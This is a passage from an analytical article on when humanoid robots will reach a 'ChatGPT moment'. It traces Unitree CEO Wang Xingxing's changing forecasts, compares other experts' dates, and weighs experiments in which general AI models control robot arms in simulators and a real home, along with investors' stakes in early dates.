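| Wozniak's coffee test (around the end of the 2000s) | an average American home | making coffee | one success | none | not named |
| Fan's physical Turing test (2025) | not specified | any | nobody can tell the result from a person's work | not specified | anyone who sees the result |
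| Zhang and colleagues' reaction test (2025) | face to face with the robot | reacting without speech for one minute | the judge can't tell it from a remotely operated robot | none | a human judge |
| Holson's olympics (2025) | wherever the entrant films | 15 named chores, later 15 more | one success within ten times Holson's time | none during the attempt, but training on the chore is allowed | Holson |
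| Huang's statements (2026) | the real world | not specified | machines "begin" to understand, reason and act | not specified | not named |
| Adoption, as with ChatGPT | wherever people use it | whatever people use it for | no agreed number of users | any, including remote operators | the public |

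## The forecast dates and the reasons given for them

Wang Xingxing's earliest date for the ChatGPT moment has moved from 2026 to 2028 and then to 2027. Wang brought it forward in October 2026, mainly because general-purpose AI models had begun to control robots without any robot training. Independent researchers have found much the same, but mostly in simulators.

### Wang's dates

Reports disagree on the forecast Wang gave at the World Robot Conference in August 2025. Bloomberg's *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says* quotes him as saying in his speech that the industry was one to three years away from its ChatGPT moment. Liu and Qiao, who drew on an interview during the conference, give one to five years. *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years* (zhangxinyue, 2025) gives three to five years in its headline and first sentence but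 one to three years further down. Wang may have given different answers on different occasions.

In July 2026, a month before Unitree's shares began trading, Wang said the moment could arrive in two to three years at the fastest, according to TechNews' *宇樹：具身智慧「ChatGPT 時刻」或最快 2~3 年內到來* (2026). In his August speech, he kept that best case and added a worst case of five to ten years. China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026) shortened this to "two to 10 years", which loses the distinction between the two cases.

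On 12 October, at an industry fair in Shanghai, Wang said the tipping point might come in as little as a year or two, as 胡 (2026) reported in *“GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？*. Ten days later, at Unitree's conference for business partners, his estimate was one to two years or two to three. 凤凰网's *AI信徒王兴兴一段话，宇树涨了54%，但考验在后面* (2026) presents these as a fast case and a slow case. 东方财富网's *宇树王兴兴：已看到物理AI被击穿的苗头* (2026) gives both ranges without these labels.

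| Date of forecast | What Wang said | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | one to three years, or one to five, or three to five, depending on the report | 2026–2028, 2026–2030 or 2028–2030 |
| November 2025 | hoped that someone would get there in 2026 or 2027 | 2026–2027 |
| July 2026 | two to three years at the fastest | 2028–2029 at the fastest |
| 20 August 2026 | two to three years at the fastest, five to ten at the slowest | 2028–2029 at the fastest, 2031–2036 at the slowest |
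| 12 October 2026 | perhaps a year or two | 2027–2028 |
| 22 October 2026 | one to two years, or two to three | 2027–2029 |
| 17 November 2026 | close to a breakthrough | no date |

Wang's best case moved by only one year between August and October. If 凤凰网 is right that three years was the slow case, he cut seven years from his worst case in about nine weeks. If he was only giving two versions of the best case, the worst case from August may still stand.

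In November, according to 钛媒体, Wang said that robots often need retraining when the setting changes, but that the technology was close to a tipping point. A robot that needs retraining in each new home would fail his test, so he was forecasting a change that had not yet begun to appear in ordinary use.

The dates are also for a first success, which would come before robots were common. China Daily reported that Wang said in the Shanghai speech that large-scale use still needed better generalization and efficiency, and that the industry would very likely solve these problems "in the next few years". He expects robots to reach commercial services sooner than homes or industry, according to 界面's *宇树科技王兴兴：目前物理AI已经看到被击穿的苗头* (2026). Robots would therefore reach homes some time after the forecast dates.

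### Other people's dates

Wang's company has not always used his dates. At a conference in July 2026, Unitree co-founder Chen Li said the moment was two to five years away, or 2028 to 2031, 凤凰网 reported. Wang He of Galbot said at the same conference that it should come by the end of 2028 if data kept accumulating and models kept improving at their current pace.

In August 2026, Wang He compared present robot models to GPT-2 and predicted that they would match GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 by 2028 (王, 2026, *银河通用王鹤：中国人形机器人出货量占全球80%以上*). OpenAI took almost four years to get from GPT-2, announced in February 2019, to ChatGPT, released in November 2022. At that pace, robots at the GPT-2 stage in August 2026 would reach the ChatGPT stage in about May 2030. Wang He's date requires robot models to improve nearly twice as fast as language models did. They might, because robotics companies can copy methods that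 language-model companies had to invent, but they also have to collect data that isn't already on the internet.

Wang Xiaogang, co-founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said in March 2026 that humanoids needed two more years, which means March 2028. He based this forecast on the amount of data. According to GMT8 Press' *Shangtang Technology Co-founder Wang Xiaogang* (2026), he put the industry's data at about 100,000 hours and said his robotics company aimed to reach 10 million hours by the end of 2027. World models and simulation would then have to provide still more data before the ChatGPT moment was possible, and his forecast would leave about three months for that.

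Raw video is already plentiful, so a hundredfold increase is less ambitious than it sounds. At the rate Figure reported when it launched Index, the company would receive 10 million hours of video of people doing chores and other work in less than eight months. It's less clear that such video would be enough, because it doesn't record the forces in a person's fingers, and the scaling law that Figure measured covered only an eightfold increase in data.

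Some forecasters expect a longer wait. 第一财经's *银河通用机器人创始人王鹤：具身智能的ChatGPT时刻2028年有望到来* (2026) links to a June interview in which Zhang Yaqin, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, estimated that physical AI would need five more years, until 2031.

Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, is more doubtful still. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that companies were collecting the wrong data. People handle objects largely by touch, and video doesn't record the signals from the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand. Speech and image recognition succeeded, he argued, because engineers already knew how to capture sound and pictures well, but they have no comparable way to capture touch. In January 2026 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in practical use would remain far below that of human hands beyond 2036.

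Wang could be right about the date even if Brooks is right about hands. Picking up toys, loading a dishwasher and wiping a table don't need a human level of touch, and Physical Intelligence's robots washed a greasy pan with simple grippers. But if a fifth of a family's requests involve buttons, peeling or helping someone dress, and the robot's hands are too clumsy for any of them, it would have to complete every other request to reach 80 percent.

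### Why Wang changed his mind

Wang's main reason in October was OpenAI's GPT-6. He said Unitree had put it on all kinds of robots and that the results were "actually very good". He added that GPT-7, which he expected in 2027, might remove the bottleneck altogether.

At the partner conference, he showed videos of GPT-6 Astra, a version of the model, controlling a robot with no training for the task. The robot painted in watercolour and rinsed its brush in a bowl of water between colours, according to 财新网's *宇树涨停 王兴兴称通用大模型可能“击穿”物理AI* (2026). 凤凰网 adds that it played Go and found its way around indoors.

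A robot trained by imitation rinses a brush if its training recordings include rinsing. GPT-6 Astra presumably knew from text and pictures that painters do this, and applied that knowledge to the bowl on the table. An owner who says "tidy the room" relies on the same kind of knowledge. But painting tolerates errors of a centimetre, which would be enough to miss a shelf and break a cup.

Wang acknowledged that large models now do planning and navigation fairly well but still make mistakes when the robot has to handle objects. Selected videos also don't show how often the robot failed.

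### How a language model moves an arm

Unlike a VLA, which outputs motor commands, a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra controls a robot through software that engineers call a harness. The harness passes camera images to the model and carries out its decisions. The model can choose each movement itself, write a program that controls the arm, or call on a VLA for a skill such as grasping.

*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested how little software a model needs to control a robot. The researchers gave coding agents, AI models that write and run programs on their own, access to ROS 2, the standard software that links a robot's sensors and motors. The agents also got some documentation, a few basic tools and an instruction to find out what the robot could do, finish the task and check the result. They had no recordings of robots doing the tasks.

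A typical attempt went like this:

1. The agent saved a camera image and a depth reading, which gives the distance to each point in view.
2. It found the object in the image and wrote a short program to calculate its position.
3. It wrote and ran commands to move the arm and close the gripper.
4. It measured the gap between the gripper's fingers and took another picture to see whether it had the object.
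5. If the grasp had failed, it worked out why and tried something else.

In one attempt, the gripper missed a ketchup bottle and knocked it over. The agent detected this from a new picture and the gap between the gripper's fingers, worked out which way the bottle was lying, picked it up and stood it in the basket. Nobody had written a routine for fallen bottles. The models in *LIBERO-PRO* that closed the gripper where a bottle used to be could not have done this.

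*MotorMind* (2026) removes the programming step. A general model that understands images and language looks at the scene, issues actions directly and adjusts to what happens, much as a person would when steering the robot by remote control, without a coding agent or a model trained on robot movements. The paper concludes that improvements in general models may lead directly to better robots, which is also the assumption behind Wang's hopes for GPT-7.

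### What the experiments found

| Test | Controller | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-Bench, 7 tasks | OpenRUA with Claude Opus 5 | simulator | 99.0% success |
| LIBERO-PRO | OpenRUA with Claude Opus 5 | simulator | 87.0% success |
| RoboCasa365, 50 kitchen tasks | OpenRUA with Claude Opus 5 | simulator | 39.4% success |
| RoboCasa365, 50 kitchen tasks | Auriga with GPT-6 Astra | simulator | 73.2% success |
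| RoboDojo, 42 tasks | GPT-6 Astra with a basic harness | simulator | 22.5% success |
| RoboDojo, 42 tasks | Auriga with GPT-6 Astra | simulator | 57.7% success |
| RobotAgentBench, single tasks | Codex | one real home | 31.9 out of 100, with partial credit |
| RobotAgentBench, open-ended requests | Codex | one real home | 6.0 out of 100, with partial credit |

Claude Opus 5 did better on CaP-Bench, which includes stacking blocks and handing an object from one arm to the other, than programs written by human experts, which succeeded 82.6 percent of the time. When the task was to fit a nut onto a peg, three earlier agents had succeeded in 0 to 9 percent of attempts, and Opus 5 succeeded every time. Chu and colleagues attribute this to its access to force readings, which the earlier agents' tools did not provide. That supports Brooks's point about touch, although a single force reading provides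 far less information than 17,000 receptors.

The kitchen results are more relevant to Wang's test. OpenRUA completed 26.3 percent of the longer tasks that appear in RoboCasa365's training data and 28.1 percent of those that don't. RLDX-1, a learned model, completed 21.3 percent of the first group and 5.0 percent of the second. The coding agent had not trained on either group, so neither was more familiar to it. General models may therefore avoid the trouble that other robots have with new chores, but so far their success rates are low on both groups.

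StellarEdge AI's Auriga, a more elaborate harness, did much better in the same kitchens. It measures positions in three dimensions, shows the model a preview of each movement and stops the arm if something goes wrong. The company also ran an experiment to separate the model's choice of actions from the arm's execution of them, letting GPT-6 Astra move objects along a path it chose without using the arm, which no real robot can do.

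| GPT-6 Astra on 210 RoboDojo attempts | All tasks | Precision tasks |
|---|---|---|
| moving objects without the arm | 76.2% | 65.0% |
| using the arm through Auriga | 59.2% | 50.0% |
| using the arm through the basic harness | 22.5% | 2.5% |

With the basic harness, GPT-6 Astra usually chose the right object and the right place for it, but the arm missed by a few millimetres, dropped the object or hit the rim of a container. These failures closely match Wang's account of errors in the last centimetres or millimetres. They are better evidence for it than the failures of narrowly trained models, which often chose the wrong target.

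The experiment also shows that the arm isn't the only problem, because the model's decisions led to success only 76.2 percent of the time without it. A rough calculation suggests that a better decision-maker alone would not be enough to reach 80 percent. Auriga's success rate with the arm is 59.2 percent, about 78 percent of its rate without the arm. If that ratio held and GPT-7 never made a wrong decision, Auriga would succeed about 78 percent of the time on these tasks. The true figure could be higher, since a better model would probably also recover from more bad grasps.

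How much a new model helps probably depends on how good the previous one was, so a GPT-7 that is much better at mathematics might be only slightly better at picking up a cup. On the hardest part of LIBERO-PRO, OpenRUA succeeded 24.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 5, 69.0 percent with GPT-6 Astra, 72.5 percent with Claude Opus 5 and 75.0 percent with Claude Fable 5.1. The jump from Sonnet to the others supports Wang's reasoning, because nobody gave the better models any robot data. But the top three results, from 200 attempts each, are close enough that chance could explain their order.

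### From simulators to homes

An agent's score in a simulator depends heavily on what the agent can see and how much help it gets. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, points out that changing either can change which abilities a task measures. Some agents have privileged information, such as the exact position of every object or the result of the simulator's check for success. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) therefore separates results that rely on such information from those achieved using only the robot's sensors.

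OpenRUA and Auriga had no such information in their main tests, which makes their results more useful. But the simulated world stood still while the model was thinking, which gave both a different advantage. In one set of tests, Opus 5's success rate rose from 50 to 70 percent when it could take 200 turns instead of 100. If each turn took ten seconds, 200 turns would last 33 minutes. A family might accept that wait for tidying a bedroom, but not for heating a pan of milk. Simulated sensors also give cleaner data than real ones, which can return no depth reading from a glass or a shiny tap.

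Simulators can also make an agent look worse than it is. In 14 attempts at opening a drawer, Opus 5 pulled it out 62 to 136 millimetres and stopped, but the simulator counted the drawer as open only past 140. Most owners would have called it open, at least in the wider cases. Chu and colleagues analyzed 413 failures. In 98 of them, as with the drawer, the instruction left out or contradicted the rule for success. Another 100 were the agent's own errors, such as letting go before the arm was in position.

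Codex's scores in real homes are the best guide to Wang's test, and they are low, especially on open-ended requests such as tidying a room. Robot models working without an agent did worse in Mao and colleagues' simulator, where none of the eight VLAs scored above 1.9 on open-ended requests or averaged more than 18.0 on the other tasks. General models therefore look more promising for open-ended requests, but no system yet measured in a home comes close to 80 percent.

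Researchers disagree about how much this progress shows. According to *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 84 simulated tasks, Malik questions whether picking up and putting down objects demonstrates competence in dexterity and dynamics, while Isola and Fu emphasise what agents could do with existing robotics tools. Malik's doubt applies to most of the tests above. A robot could do very well on them and still be unable to shake out a duvet, which moves differently from a block.

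The results justify making Wang's best-case date slightly earlier, since the models can now do something that robots trained on recordings do badly. His worst case is still plausible because the home results fall too far short of his test and GPT-7 can't improve a robot's fingers.

### Robots that improve themselves

Wang's other reason for optimism is a way to speed up development, which he calls the "self-evolution" of physical AI. He first proposed it at a lunch after Unitree's listing on 19 August, according to 陈 (2026), in *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲*. The August and September descriptions, in China Daily and by 赵, give the steps:

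1. An AI model searches research papers for ideas.
2. It writes code to control a robot.
3. It trains and tests the result in a simulator.
4. Unitree runs the new version on real robots.
5. AI models and people score what the robots did.
6. The system keeps the versions that worked well and uses the scores to start again.

At present, engineers do most of this by hand. Wang said in October that people would only need to give an occasional push or some feedback, and that they might do less as the models gained experience. *物理AI进入爆发前夜？* (东方财富网, 2026) reported that he also expects each better general model to improve the loop. If so, GPT-7 would help Unitree both by controlling robots and by designing their software.

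The idea is plausible. StellarEdge AI used failures in RoboDojo to improve Auriga's tools over 13 versions. Success on the 42 tasks rose from 36.2 percent with the fifth version to 57.7 percent with the last, with no robot training, but StellarEdge AI could reset the simulator after every failure. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines the separate question of whether AI models can do the engineering, by having coding agents train robot models, build harnesses and design mechanical parts.

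凤凰网 describes Unitree's version as a framework in preliminary research, and Wang called automation in robotics rather primitive. On 5 November 2026 he said that robotics companies, including Unitree, had made slower progress on it than developers of large AI models.

In the same speech, he said testing with 10,000 robots would be "entirely manageable in terms of cost and technology", according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026). The cost does look manageable. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Unitree's small R1 humanoid was priced at 39,900 yuan ($5,900), so 10,000 of them would cost about 399 million yuan ($59 million), and the company raised $900 million when it listed. It would still be a big change for Unitree, which spent only about 265 million yuan on research and development from 2023 to 2025.

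With a fleet that size, developers could measure progress very quickly. If half the robots ran an old version and half a new one, one attempt per robot would almost always be enough to detect an improvement from 80 to 83 percent, as long as the attempts were independent.

Scoring the attempts and resetting the rooms could be harder to manage. If each robot made an attempt every ten minutes for eight hours a day, there would be 480,000 attempts a day. At ten seconds per attempt, Unitree would need about 170 full-time people to score them. If someone also had to spend two minutes messing up the room again after each attempt, it would need another 2,000. AI models could take over most of the scoring, and robots might learn to reset their own rooms, but both would have to work reliably before the loop could run at that speed.

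The robots' locations also matter. Ten thousand robots in identical test rooms would probably become excellent at working in those rooms but not necessarily in others, which is the problem Wang started with. Spreading them over thousands of different homes would provide the variety that helped π0.5, but Unitree would need thousands of families willing to let unfinished robots practise in their homes.

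### Who gains from an early date

Wang has a strong financial interest in what investors believe about these dates. Unitree's shares closed 460 percent higher on their first day of trading, 19 August. The listing had valued the company at $9 billion, so the rise implies a value of about $50 billion. That price makes sense only if investors expect robots to do far more than they can now.

The next day, Wang told the conference that the breakthrough might take ten years and that Unitree's robots were still less efficient than people. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the shares fell about 19 percent that day, which took nearly $10 billion off the company's value. A 财新网 headline links the drop at the opening to his remark that robots were not ready for large-scale factory work. Some investors would probably have sold after such a rise whatever he said.

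The August forecast deserves more trust than most, because a founder who wanted to push up the share price would not have given that speech. Caution does have some advantages for the head of a newly listed company, since shareholders can hold him accountable for a promise he fails to keep. Wang had also given the same best case in July, before the company had a share price to protect. Neither point suggests that he privately expected the breakthrough sooner than he said.

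There is more reason to doubt the October forecasts. Wang gave the second at a conference where Unitree was promoting its robots to business partners, and his argument suited a company with strong hardware and weaker AI. If OpenAI supplies the brain, investors have less reason to worry that Unitree's own is behind. 财新网 gives this as one reason for the rise in Unitree's shares, along with government policy. The shares rose by the 20 percent daily limit on 23 October, the day after the speech, and closed at 624 yuan. Unitree had released its own AI model for robots, UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, in September, but 凤凰网 noted that it was not demonstrated live at the conference.

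It would be unfair to conclude that Wang changed the forecast to help Unitree's share price. The shares hit a low of 404.3 yuan on 15 October, three days after he first gave the forecast of one or two years, so the forecast alone did not lift them. GPT-6 was also a real development, and the researchers who tested general models on robots have no obvious stake in Unitree.

The other optimists have interests too. Wang He's company sells robots that run its own model, and Wang Xiaogang's forecast depends on data that his company plans to collect. Most of the people who give early dates would benefit if investors believed them, which is a reason to favour later dates. In August, Wang Xingxing gave a best case of 2028 to 2029, which is more reasonable than 2027. His slower range of 2031 to 2036 also deserves serious consideration, though he no longer mentions it.
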